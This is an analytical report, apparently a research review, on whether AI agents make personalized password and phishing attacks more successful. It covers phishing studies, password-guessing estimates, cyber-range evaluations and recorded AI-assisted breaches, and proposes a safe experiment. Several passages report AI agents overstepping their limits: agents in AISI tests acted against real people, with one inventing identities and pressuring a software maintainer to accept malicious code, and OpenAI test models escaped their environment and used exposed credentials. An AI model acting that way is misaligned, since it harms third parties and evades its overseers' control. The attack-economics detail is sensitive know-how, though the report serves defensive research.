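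Palmieri's team selected the studies from a curated collection, so a different search might have turned up others. Still, their review suggests that an accuracy figure from a single paper should carry little weight. They also found that researchers had tested agents only when nobody was trying to mislead them. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) raises a similar concern: models that read social media profiles might follow instructions planted on a page, and few researchers have studied how well they resist. People can also make a profile inaccurate simply by posting false details, such as a wrong birthday.

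Test design can also change the conclusion. Palmieri and colleagues describe a multiple-choice benchmark on which GPT-4o scored 91% and human security experts averaged 72%. In another test, which followed the actual work of security analysts, the analysts judged no model's reports on complex attackers good enough to accept. Finding a professor's office number is more like answering the multiple-choice questions, while deciding which of three people named Mira Holt owns a shop account is more like the analysts' work.

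### Do the facts make phishing work better?

An attacker can also use personal facts to persuade someone to hand over a password. Three of the studies above tested personalized phishing emails. A fourth, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), sent model-written emails to older volunteers without researching them individually.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Personalized or AI-written emails |
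|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people from universities | Generic email: 12% clicked. Written by experts: 54% | Automated: 54% clicked. Automated, with human corrections: 56% |
| Kim and colleagues | 60 academics and other professionals, who only said what they would do | Written without a web search: 10% (GPT-4o) and 21.7% (Claude) would click | Written after a web search: 20% and 26.7% would click |
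| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | None | 11% clicked at least one email |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 7,700 university employees | Generic: 3.7% (AI) and 4.1% (human) clicked. Personalized by a human: 24.2% | Automated: 10.4% of delivered emails got a click |

The 2024 experiment found no evidence that an agent's research on each recipient added anything to knowing that the recipients were students or researchers. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, about a research opportunity that would suit almost anyone at a university, and it did as well as the emails based on individual profiles. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

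Kim and colleagues found that three more people out of 60 said they would click an email by Claude when it used web search, and six more said so for GPT-4o. They write in the abstract that agents "boosted" the click rate by 46.67%, but that number is the share of people who said they would click the most successful of seven types of email, not an increase. The volunteers knew they were in a study, and nobody sent them the emails.

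Czybik and colleagues ran the strongest of these experiments. They sent real emails to a whole workforce, and their automated personalized emails got nearly three times as many clicks as the generic ones. Part of that difference comes from who received each kind, because only employees with public information could get a personalized email, and most of the generic emails went to employees without any. About 600 employees with public information also received generic emails, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Among comparable people, the click rate for personalized emails was therefore somewhat less than double the rate for generic ones.

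Even this smaller gain may not be due to personal facts alone. One generic email imitated a password reset and closely resembled the university's earlier training exercises, while the personalized ones were mostly about academic events and collaborations, so some employees may have preferred the academic subjects. The university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates. The researchers also set the spam filter to let every message through, but this seems to have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

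Longer profiles did not lead to more clicks. About 12% to 13% of people with short or medium-length profiles clicked a personalized email, compared with 6.3% of those with the longest profiles. The models tended to rephrase long profiles in general terms, so fewer specific details reached the emails. People who are prominent online may also be more careful. A researcher who had the same sources and seven minutes per person got clicks from 24.2% of recipients, which suggests that the models were limited more by how they used the information than by the information they had. That comparison rests on one skilled writer and 99 delivered emails, but it suggests that better models could get more clicks.

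Other experiments provide less evidence about personalization. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared model-written emails with human-written ones at a large university, but did not tailor the emails to individuals. It found the two kinds about equally effective, according to Czybik and colleagues. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used people's ratings of how suspicious emails seemed, which do not measure how often people fall for them.

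### From a click to an account

Heiding and Lermen write that their emails "compromised" 12 of the 108 older volunteers, but those people had only clicked a link. Their browser then opened a page explaining the study. None of the field experiments in the table recorded whether anyone would have typed in a password. For an attacker who wants an account, the chance of success is

$$\Pr(\text{click}) \times \Pr(\text{password entered} \mid \text{click}) \times \Pr(\text{account opens} \mid \text{password entered})$$

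If 30% of the people who click enter a password and 40% of those passwords open the account (both figures are invented), a click rate of 10.4% gives a compromise rate of 1.2%, and the 6% click rate for generic emails gives 0.7%. On accounts worth $200, the difference is worth about $1 per person, far more than the three cents it cost to personalize an email.

The calculation assumes that the same share of clickers enter a password after either kind of email, which may be wrong. Someone who clicks a fake password reset expects to type a password, while someone who clicks a conference invitation may become suspicious when the next page asks for one. An attacker could personalize a request for login details instead. The survey by Kim and colleagues tested such emails, though it measured stated intentions to click rather than actual clicks. In it, 33% of people said they would click one written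 by Claude, and 25% one written by GPT-4o. For the general-purpose emails the models wrote after a web search, the figures were 26.7% and 20%.

Heiding and colleagues faced the same gap when they estimated profits. They found no credible figure for how often a click earns an attacker money, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale or similar result. At those rates, a 54% click rate means about 0.3% to 4.3% of targets earn the attacker money. Depending on the rate, the attacker would have to target between roughly 2,900 and 54,000 people to recover the cost of building the system. Their claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable therefore depends heavily on rates borrowed from marketing.

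### From gathered facts to password guesses

*Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* comes closest to connecting public profiles with passwords. In the study, older language models labeled passwords as strong or weak. A tool called SODA ADVANCE built profiles of 100 consenting volunteers from social networks, starting with each person's name and photo. With the fuller profiles, the share of Claude's "strong" labels that were correct rose from 76% to 89%, but its overall accuracy rose only from 75% to 77%.

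The test passwords were artificial, though. A program had built the weak ones from personal details, so a profile containing those details naturally helps a model recognize them. The result does not show how often the volunteers' own passwords contained anything SODA ADVANCE found, and the researchers do not report how accurate the profiles were.

Research on guessing has the opposite limitation. It uses passwords that people really chose, but supplies the facts from the leaked records themselves. PassLLM, the language model trained to guess passwords, had this advantage, as did the model tested on the Chinese railway accounts. A rough calculation shows how much gaps and errors might reduce it. Suppose an agent finds correct facts for a share *r* of people and profiles the wrong person for a share *w*. For everyone else it finds nothing, and the attacker tries common passwords. If facts about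 the wrong person never help, then

$$S_{\text{agent}} = r\,S_{\text{facts}} + (1 - r - w)\,S_{\text{common}}$$

The table combines the railway results for five guesses with the coverage found in the profiling studies.

| Facts available to the attacker | Success within five guesses | Gain over common passwords |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | None |
| Correct for 51.8% of people, nothing for the rest | 2.9% | 2.0 points |
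| Correct for 88%, nothing for 8%, wrong person for 4% | 4.3% | 3.4 points |
| Complete and correct for everyone | 4.8% | 3.9 points |

By this estimate, finding nothing is a bigger problem than confusing two people. When the agent cannot profile someone, the attacker loses the 3.9-point advantage. When it confuses two people, the attacker loses 4.8 points, only slightly more, because the common passwords displaced by guesses about the wrong person rarely work anyway. Mix-ups would do much more harm to an attack based on old passwords, because the right person's leaked password is such a good first guess.

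The estimates in the middle two rows are probably too high, because they assume that a successful profile contains everything the railway model had. Birth dates, usernames and names were the most common facts in the railway passwords. Kim and colleagues had their agents look for names, email addresses, phone numbers, offices and web pages. The example profile that Heiding and colleagues published covers research interests, papers and colleagues. Neither study reports how often an agent found a birth date or a username. Phone numbers, which the agents found for most professors, appeared in under 3% of the railway passwords.

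Agents might also find useful facts that the guessing studies never tested. Leaked account records do not usually list a pet, a partner or a favorite team, so researchers cannot easily measure how much these details would help. People who reveal a lot about themselves may also choose different passwords from people who reveal little, so the success rate for people an agent can profile may differ from the average.

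Because profiling costs so little, even a small improvement in guessing could be profitable. At three cents per person and $200 per account, an attacker breaks even if the profiles raise the share of accounts opened by 0.015 percentage points. At the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues spent, the profiles would have to raise it by 0.5 to 2 points. These low costs support Carlini and colleagues' argument that language models make it cheap to give each target individual attention, at least for the research itself. Two or three cents is far below the $2 per person assumed in the earlier examples, although profiles that cheap may lack the facts that matter most for passwords.

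Researchers could measure part of the link between gathering personal information and guessing a password without accessing live accounts. They could take the leaked data from a guessing study, delete some of the facts or replace them with a stranger's, and run the same guesser again. Repeating this for different kinds of facts would show how quickly the advantage from personal information shrinks and whether a missing birth date matters more than a missing phone number. To choose realistic error rates, they would also need volunteers to check each fact in an agent's profile of them, including their birth date and usernames. If agents found birth dates for only one person in ten, for example, the railway results would greatly overstate how much an agent's research helps in guessing passwords.

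## Do agents take over accounts in cyber-offense evaluations?

Agents now break into entire simulated company networks without human help, and they take over staff accounts on the way. These evaluations are good evidence that agents have the technical skill for a personalized credential attack. But they don't measure the success rate of one, because none of the evaluations covered here starts with public information about a person and ends with access to that person's account.

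### What the evaluations test

Researchers often test agents' hacking ability with isolated puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The agent gets a flawed program or website and must recover a hidden string of text, the "flag". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, uses 70 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The tasks cover subjects like cryptography and finding flaws in software, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

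AISI's cyber range The Last Ones is a simulated company network in which an agent must combine 32 steps across about 20 machines. According to The Decoder, the agent starts out connected to the network but has no passwords and must steal some as it goes.

Comparisons with human testers mostly measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones. It also tracks the length, in expert hours, of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. As of February 2026, that length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two models released since then have exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These comparisons have the same gaps as the puzzles or networks they are based on.

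| | Is one person the target? | Public information about that person? | Live login? | Second factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzles | No | No | At most a test website | Rarely, if at all |
| Simulated company networks | No, any useful account will do | No, or only a list of usernames | Working logins for invented staff | Rarely, if at all |
| Personalized credential attack | Yes | Often | Yes, at a real service | Depends on the account |

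Puzzle scores can also overstate hacking skill. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges by six models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of the attempts that recovered the flag, only 62% to 87% demonstrably involved an attack, depending on the set of challenges. In the others, the agent had, for example, found the flag exposed or worked it out without attacking anything.

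Measuring uplift requires knowing whether the agent guessed Mira's password or found it leaked online, because an attacker with ordinary software might have found the same leak. The difference would not matter to a real attacker, since the password opens the account either way.

### The newest results

Success on simulated networks rose quickly during 2026. AISI reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and in December it published results for a harder network, Zero Energy.

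| Simulated network | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. A model that solves three of ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from three to six may be partly luck. The change on Zero Energy is much clearer, since one generation of OpenAI's models never solved it and the next always did.

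Some objections to the earlier tests don't apply to Zero Energy. The first two networks were small and undefended, and their designers had planted a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models broke into Zero Energy without human help, although it had stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an attacker using the public versions might be less successful. The result led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to urge organizations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

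The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, found a similar jump on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On longer scenarios that require a complete attack, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27%. But neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may be no better at getting past a login page that looks for suspicious behavior, although passing for a normal customer may take different skills from the ones Irregular tested.

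OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting software flaws and found previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems. These abilities could threaten any service that runs flawed software, but they don't help an agent work out which password a particular person chose.

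### How much depended on passwords

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025), an older academic experiment, shows in more detail how an agent uses passwords inside a network. Happe and Cito built the agent from two OpenAI models from 2024 and had it attack a publicly available training network whose invented staff are *Game of Thrones* characters. They ran it six times, for up to two hours each time. It took over one to three accounts per run, and five different accounts in all.

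The agent attacked passwords in every run. Guessing or cracking passwords was its most common type of task, making up 62 of the 209 tasks in the top ten categories. This figure counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and does not separate weak passwords from reused ones. The network's designers had also deliberately included weak passwords and other faults, so the result can't show how common such passwords are in real companies.

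The agent recognized the theme of the usernames and tried to tailor its guesses by suggesting passwords related to each character. It also searched shared files and always noticed a password written in a script. But when it read a password hint in a message between two characters, it did not connect their names with the accounts it had found or add the hint to its list of guesses. Personalized attacks depend on this kind of connection. Current models might well make it, and testing them on the same network would be an easy way to check.

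The researchers gave the agent a list of possible usernames in place of an initial search of public sources, so the experiment did not test whether it could find them. They also prohibited repeated guessing at live logins because real attackers avoid it, since it is easy to detect and locks accounts. The agent could still try a few likely passwords across many accounts, or guess without limit offline once it had stolen a scrambled password.

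Happe and Cito put the average cost at $17.47 per account, which is the average of the six runs' averages. Dividing the total spending of about $139 by all 11 takeovers gives $12.63, and dividing it by the five different accounts gives $27.79. All three figures are well below the $200 that access to a consumer account was worth in the earlier examples, and a staff account that leads to the rest of a company may be worth much more. But these runs cost about $23 each on average, and the agent could take over any account on a network full of planted faults. Spending $23 on one chosen customer with a 2% chance of success would lose money, because the average return would be only $4.

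The need for human help has become less of a limitation since those older models. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested six systems on seven types of hacking task, including attacks on passwords. On the password tasks, people had to intervene one to 11 times, depending on the system. No system intercepted login details in transit, a task that requires reacting to network traffic as it happens. The later results on Zero Energy, achieved without human help, suggest that these figures are a poor guide to current agents.

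### What the published studies leave out

A wider literature review shows the same gap. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. The counts below overlap because one paper can cover several stages of an attack.

| Stage of an attack | Papers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gathering information about the target | 17 |
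| Getting initial access | 14 |
| Whole attack from start to finish | 14 |
| Gaining higher privileges on a machine | 3 |
| Moving from one machine to others | 2 |

The same 14 papers appear in the second and third rows, and they are among the 17 in the first row. The survey does not count the other three under initial access, although in at least one of them the agent went on to exploit software flaws. In this survey, "information" means details about machines, services and weak points, not birthdays or usernames, so the 17 papers are less relevant to personalized attacks than they might seem. Nie and colleagues found only one paper on access control, about writing access rules for cloud software, and none that tested how well a login system resists an agent.

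The survey excludes preprints, which leaves out much recent work. For *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) searched for influential preprints as well as peer-reviewed papers. They list automated attack chains and social engineering (manipulating people) as separate uses of agents. Published experiments are divided in the same way. Some test how well agents profile people and write phishing emails, and others test how well agents break into networks.

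The survey by Nie and colleagues includes no study that goes from public information about a person to access to that person's account. A company or government may have run one privately, and a recent preprint may describe one. But this report has no published rate to cite, and multiplying results from separate tests would not produce a reliable one. For example, an agent that profiles 88% of volunteers and solves every run of Zero Energy does not have an 88% chance of opening Mira's account.

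### Does general hacking ability carry over?

An agent that can plan a long attack, recover from mistakes and use stolen passwords should probably be able to look someone up, run a password-guessing program and try the results. Researching one person by hand took about 23 minutes in the study by Heiding and colleagues, compared with 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones. Filling in a login form is also much easier than finding an unknown flaw in a browser.

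These tests came closest to targeting individuals by accident. In July 2026, AISI was running 122 attempts at two simulated networks, with open internet access and safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in ten of them. Nine of those ten were among the 43 attempts that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer.

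The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Because the agent was trying to get code approved, the incident provides little evidence of how often an agent could get into someone's account. It does suggest that a current agent can research people and try to deceive them without being asked to do either.

Being able to carry out every step still doesn't make an attack succeed. A network attack is easier in one important way, because the agent can usually start with whichever account is weakest. If each of *n* accounts has a probability *p* of having a password the agent can guess, the chance that at least one of them does is

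$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

assuming the accounts are independent. If *p* is 3%, an agent facing 100 staff accounts has a 95% chance of finding a way in. An agent that wants Mira's account has a 3% chance. More skill can't raise that much if her password is random and has never leaked.

An attacker who will accept any customer's account has better odds, and at the same 3% success rate would expect to guess about 30 passwords per 1,000 customers. The network results are therefore more relevant to attacks at scale than to an attack on one chosen person. They still overstate the reward, because one staff account may lead to a whole company, while a customer's password opens only that customer's account.

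Mistakes also matter less inside a test network. About 36% of the commands that Happe and Cito's agent issued were invalid, but it took over at least one account every time because it could usually try again. An agent limited to ten attempts at a login page can make far fewer mistakes, though newer agents probably issue fewer invalid commands.

A common objection to these evaluations is that the networks lack real defenses. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy weakens this objection for company networks, but it is less informative about consumer accounts, because someone who already has a connection inside a company may be able to avoid the main login. At Mira's shop, the agent starts outside and has to get past the login page.

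The objection is not a reason to assume that agents would usually fail, because a small online shop with no second factor and no limit on guesses may be an easier target than Zero Energy.

Strong hacking ability might even make personalized attacks less attractive. An agent that finds a flaw in the shop's software could open every customer's account without knowing anything about Mira or her old passwords. This would be a serious new danger, but better guessing or better passwords would make no difference to it.

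### A safe test that would settle the question

Researchers could measure the missing success rate without attacking anyone's real account. They would recruit adults who agree to have an agent research them, and give each person an account at a service built for the study. Participants would choose a password as they normally would and use the account for a few weeks, perhaps to collect their payments, since many would probably pick a throwaway password for an account they had no reason to care about.

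The researchers would then make identical copies of each account, so they can test every attack method on the same passwords with the same ten-guess limit. They would compare several alternatives with an agent that can research the participants.

| Compare the agent with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| A program that tries common passwords and the username | Everything the agent's research and tailoring add |
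| A program that tries an old password and simple variants | What the agent adds to ordinary password reuse |
| The same agent with no information about the person | The value of the public information |
| A skilled person with the same tools and information | Any gain in skill, and the labor saved |

The second comparison needs an old password, which participants could choose to supply. The agent would get it too, since otherwise the test would mix up the value of the agent with the value of the leak. The consulting firm Booz Allen already does something similar for company networks, scoring models with and without supplied login details.

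For every attempt, the researchers would record whether the password was correct, whether the account opened, what the attempt cost and how much human time it took. They could add a second factor to some copies of each account to measure how many correct passwords still fail to open it. They should also trace each success to its source, as Milner and colleagues did for puzzles. If most of the agent's successes came from common passwords, its research would have added little.

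The study would need more people than most of the profiling experiments had. If simple software opened 3% of the accounts and the agent opened 5%, researchers using separate groups of participants would need about 1,500 accounts per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they instead tested both methods on copies of the same accounts, about 800 participants would be enough, assuming the agent opened 3% that the software missed and missed 1% that the software opened.

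A study of personal accounts would need as much planning for safety as for its measurements. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most testing after tightening control of internet access, monitoring runs as they happen and reconsidering its test design. The study could apply the same measures in two stages. First, the agent would research participants through a connection that lets it read public pages but not send messages, submit forms or create accounts. The researchers would then cut off its internet access and connect it only to the copied login service.

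Some accounts in this test would be impossible to open because their owners use random passwords. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push agents toward unauthorized methods, a risk that many hacking tests avoid. The agent would need clear permission to give up, and its score should not reward it for persisting. Researchers also can't rely only on the agent's good behavior for protection, since 70 of the 100 papers surveyed by Nie and colleagues did not measure whether their agents stayed within limits or behaved reliably under attack.

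Participants need protection too, because some will reuse a real password even if warned not to. The service should store passwords only as salted hashes, and the system should delete the agent's guesses after scoring them. Anyone whose password the agent guessed would get a private warning to change it wherever else they use it. The researchers would also have to delete the profiles and keep the agent from collecting details about participants' relatives, who never agreed to take part.

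The study would bar the agent from contacting participants, their phone companies or a real help desk, so its success rate would cover only guessing and reuse, not attacks that work by deceiving someone. Researchers could add a mock help desk staffed by actors who know they are in a test, but the actors would probably be more alert than busy employees and harder to fool.

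## What do recorded attacks show?

In the best-documented attacks of 2025 and 2026, agents let one person or a small group attack many organizations quickly and cheaply. None of these attacks clearly involved an agent guessing someone's password from personal facts. The closest case was a list of password guesses tailored to an organization, all of which failed.

| Case | How the attacker got credentials or access | What the AI did |
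|---|---|---|
| Firewalls in more than 55 countries, early 2026 | Weak and commonly reused passwords | Planned attacks and wrote software |
| Water utility, early 2026 | Guesses partly specific to the utility, all wrong | Picked the login page, wrote the list and ran the attempts |
| Cloud break-in, second quarter of 2026 | Harvested credentials after breaking in | Scanned for credentials and collected them |
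| OpenAI's test models, July 2026 | Found credentials exposed in public | Acted without a human attacker |
| 27 companies, September 2026 | Weaknesses found by scanning | Scanned and broke in, with a few prompts per target |
| Online marketplace, October 2026 | Tried stolen logins unchanged | Probably nothing |
| Payment companies, November 2026 | Software flaws | Scanned, and probably took the card data |

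### Thousands of credentials in six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026) describes the case that sounds most like a password attack. The attacker, who was probably after money, had already broken into an organization's cloud infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to set up a team of agents. In under six hours, the agents collected thousands of credentials, handling errors without an operator. CyberInsider notes that the credentials belonged to third parties.

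The agents harvested these credentials by copying them from where they were stored. They did not have to guess, so this case has no equivalent of success within *k* guesses. A random 20-character password is as easy to copy as "mira1988". Many harvested credentials are also keys that one program uses to log in to another, and knowing someone's birthday does not help guess those. Google's investigators separately found an exposed server with software that could organize and check more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services.

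Harvesting could still help personalized attacks indirectly, because attackers can use any personal passwords they steal as old passwords in later attacks. If agents make harvesting faster, attackers will have more recent passwords for more people, and plain credential stuffing will work better.

According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the operation's speed and independence mattered more than its methods, which were not new. SiliconANGLE writes that Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets, while CyberInsider writes more narrowly that Google had seen no attacker use a system that finds and exploits previously unknown flaws entirely on its own. The narrower version fits the six-hour case better. Both may already be out of date, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (November 2026) describes attackers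 as increasingly deploying autonomous teams of agents.

OpenAI's case also involved credentials that nobody had to guess. In July 2026, its models gained access to internal data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately reduced. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, lists the incident among cases of agents escaping their test environments. The security company SOCRadar says that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over five days. OpenAI found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials in a small number of cases, including four accounts on four services.

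### Attempts to tailor an attack

The attack on the water utility came closest to targeted guessing. The intruders were using Anthropic's Claude inside the utility's office network when it found a server connected to the utility's industrial equipment. The server's login page required a single password. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation and wrote a list of default credentials and ones specific to the victim. According to SecurityWeek, Claude then ran two rounds of automated attempts, all of which failed.

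The agent did the research, wrote the guesses and tried them, which is the kind of work agents would do under the scale view. But the list was tailored to an organization rather than a person, and the password may not have been one that anybody chose for themselves. A single failure is also weak evidence about how well the method works, since even an attack that succeeds 20% of the time would usually fail on a given attempt.

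Phishing provides clearer examples of personalization. Cisco Talos, a security research group, followed a campaign that was still running in late June 2026. The attacker sent people tailored documents that led to fake Microsoft login pages, and used the contact list in each hijacked mailbox to find more targets. Software generated the documents, but this doesn't require a language model, since an ordinary template can insert a person's name and employer. An agent's uplift here would be the number of extra people who enter a password because its message is better than the template's.

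Paubox, an email security company, describes agents that compromised 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records in the first four days of July 2026. The operation then spread to suppliers and at least seven energy companies. Paubox discusses the case alongside agents that research a company and write to its staff, work that used to limit how many organizations one attacker could handle. If the agents got into the 85 accounts by researching and writing to staff, this is the best real example of the scale view. The success rate is unknown without the number of people approached, since 85 accounts could be half of 170 people or 1% of 8,500.

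### Speed, scale and cost

The clearest cost figures come from a single operator who attacked companies to steal their customers' card details. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes an investigation of the attacks by the security company Gambit. Between September 10 and 15, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies. Getting in usually took less than a day, and the operator typed only a few prompts per target. Gambit estimates that the whole campaign, which began in July, cost $12,000 to $18,000.

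The $25 in the headline is the average price of a completed scan, whether or not it led to a break-in. If each of the 105 projects needed one scan, scanning cost about $100 per compromised company. This is trivial compared with what the operator took, because all 600,000 cards came from two of the companies.

Later campaigns followed the same pattern. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) relays a Reuters report on an operator who targeted more than 1,200 sites, mostly online stores, from September 25 and breached over 100 companies. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that in November someone attacked 26 payment and affiliate companies, spent about $3 per target, and took card data from three. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds* (2026) describes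 a case in which agents used flaws in one software product to compromise 395 organizations.

These campaigns support half of the scale view. Carlini and colleagues predicted that attackers would be able to study many targets in depth, and one operator can now have agents examine hundreds of websites individually. The campaigns also weaken the argument from criminal forums. Hughes and colleagues found little sign there of agents running attacks, but their data ended in July 2026, before most of these campaigns.

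The operators used agents to study companies' websites, not to research individual customers. Florêncio and Herley's rule that attackers choose whatever pays best would explain this, since breaking into one shop may yield every customer's card details.

Unusually for recorded attacks, the October and November reports include the number of targets as well as the number of successes. The October operator breached roughly one company for every 12 sites attempted, and the November operator took card data from about one target in nine. Neither figure measures success per account, which would require the number of people targeted, the number of guesses allowed for each and the number of accounts broken into. No report on these campaigns includes all three.

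### What would have happened without AI

Uplift depends on a comparison that real attacks do not provide. If an attacker tries *N*<sub>1</sub> targets with AI and succeeds with a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of them, and would have tried *N*<sub>0</sub> without it and succeeded with a share *p*<sub>0</sub>, then the number of additional successes is

$$\text{uplift} = N_1 p_1 - N_0 p_0$$

Incident reports usually give only the first product. The second has to come from someone's judgment of what the attacker could have done alone.

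AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker tried commonly reused passwords on login pages that were open to the internet and had no second factor. A simple program can do this kind of untargeted guessing. AI helped mostly with planning and with writing software to run the operation and sort through what it found.

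The attacker had left plans, notes and code on a public server, so Amazon could see both failures and successes. The attacker could not fix failed attacks or adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan. When a target was well defended, the attacker moved on. Amazon concludes that AI made the attacker more efficient and able to work at a larger scale, but not more skilled, and that an operation this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

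The 600 compromised firewalls are therefore *N*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub>. The uplift is 540 if the same attacker would have compromised 60 without AI, and 100 if they would have compromised 500. Amazon's analysis suggests a large increase in *N*, but there is no sign that AI made any single password guess more likely to work. Other attackers could also have found the weak passwords, so some of those firewalls might have been compromised anyway.

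Other reports make similar comparisons in less detail. In August 2025, Anthropic described a user who ran a data theft and extortion operation with its coding agent and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. The Star's *Anthropic says attacker used AI tool in widespread hacks* (2025) reports the company's view that one person had operated like an entire team and that the attacks would otherwise have been harder and slower. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attackers in the wider campaign that included the water utility compromised several organizations by hand, so they could do some of this without AI.

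Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* finds that most AI-enabled activity in the first half of 2026 added to existing methods. Exceptions include a working attack on a previously unknown flaw that criminals built with AI, which Google documented in May. AI can still help attackers without giving them new methods, because an old method can do much more damage when one person can use it on hundreds of targets.

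### Bots that pose as agents

It can be hard to tell whether an attack involved AI. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software that identified itself as a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the login page and returned an error. According to the security company Cequence, the visits were credential stuffing by software posing as the agent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*).

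The fake agents made about one and a half times as many visits as Cequence counted from genuine agents across five industries that week. Anyone who added up "AI agent" traffic by name would have gotten a total that was about 60% fake. They might then have reported a wave of AI-run password attacks, although credential stuffing doesn't require AI.

Agents can also be mistaken for ordinary users. Cequence also found a genuine agent, launched by a large consumer platform in September, that presented itself to a telecom company as an ordinary desktop browser. It was soon making 19,000 to 32,000 requests a day, signing in and completing multi-factor authentication, apparently for real customers. It was detectable because its traffic adopted a browser update within about 48 hours, while the company's other customers took two weeks. An attacker's agent could hide in the same way, and there is no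 reason to expect such missed agents to cancel out the cases where other traffic is mistaken for an agent.

Even the failed visits to the marketplace are hard to interpret. The stolen passwords may have been wrong, or the site may have refused the traffic without checking the passwords, so the errors are not evidence that the list would have failed elsewhere.

### Which attacks become public

Several of these cases became public because the attacker was careless. Investigators worked from exposed or recovered servers in the firewall, September and November cases, and from an archive of the operation's own files in the case of the 85 accounts. Attackers who leave their records on an open server are probably not typical, and may be less skilled than those who haven't been caught.

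AI companies learn of attacks by monitoring how people use their models, but each company sees only the use of its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools* (2025) describes an Iranian group that revealed the address of its control server while asking Gemini for help with a script. But the operator in the September case used models from three companies, so no one company saw everything. SiliconANGLE also mentions a suspected Chinese-linked group that ran openly available models inside hijacked cloud accounts, where no AI company could monitor the prompts. Nor could AI companies see an attacker running a trained password guesser at home.

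Personalized attacks are especially hard to spot from prompts because a request to find someone's birthday and usernames looks harmless, unlike a request to break into a firewall. After analyzing malicious accounts on its own models, Anthropic expects it to become harder to judge how dangerous users are from their requests.

When someone logs in with the right password, the service can't tell whether they guessed it, found it in a leak or tricked the owner into revealing it. If the third guess from a personal list works, the login record looks much like that of an owner who mistyped twice. Islam and colleagues had login requests recorded as they happened, but still could not check the guesses for personal facts. A service could check by comparing each failed guess with the owner's name and birth date during the login and storing only whether they matched.

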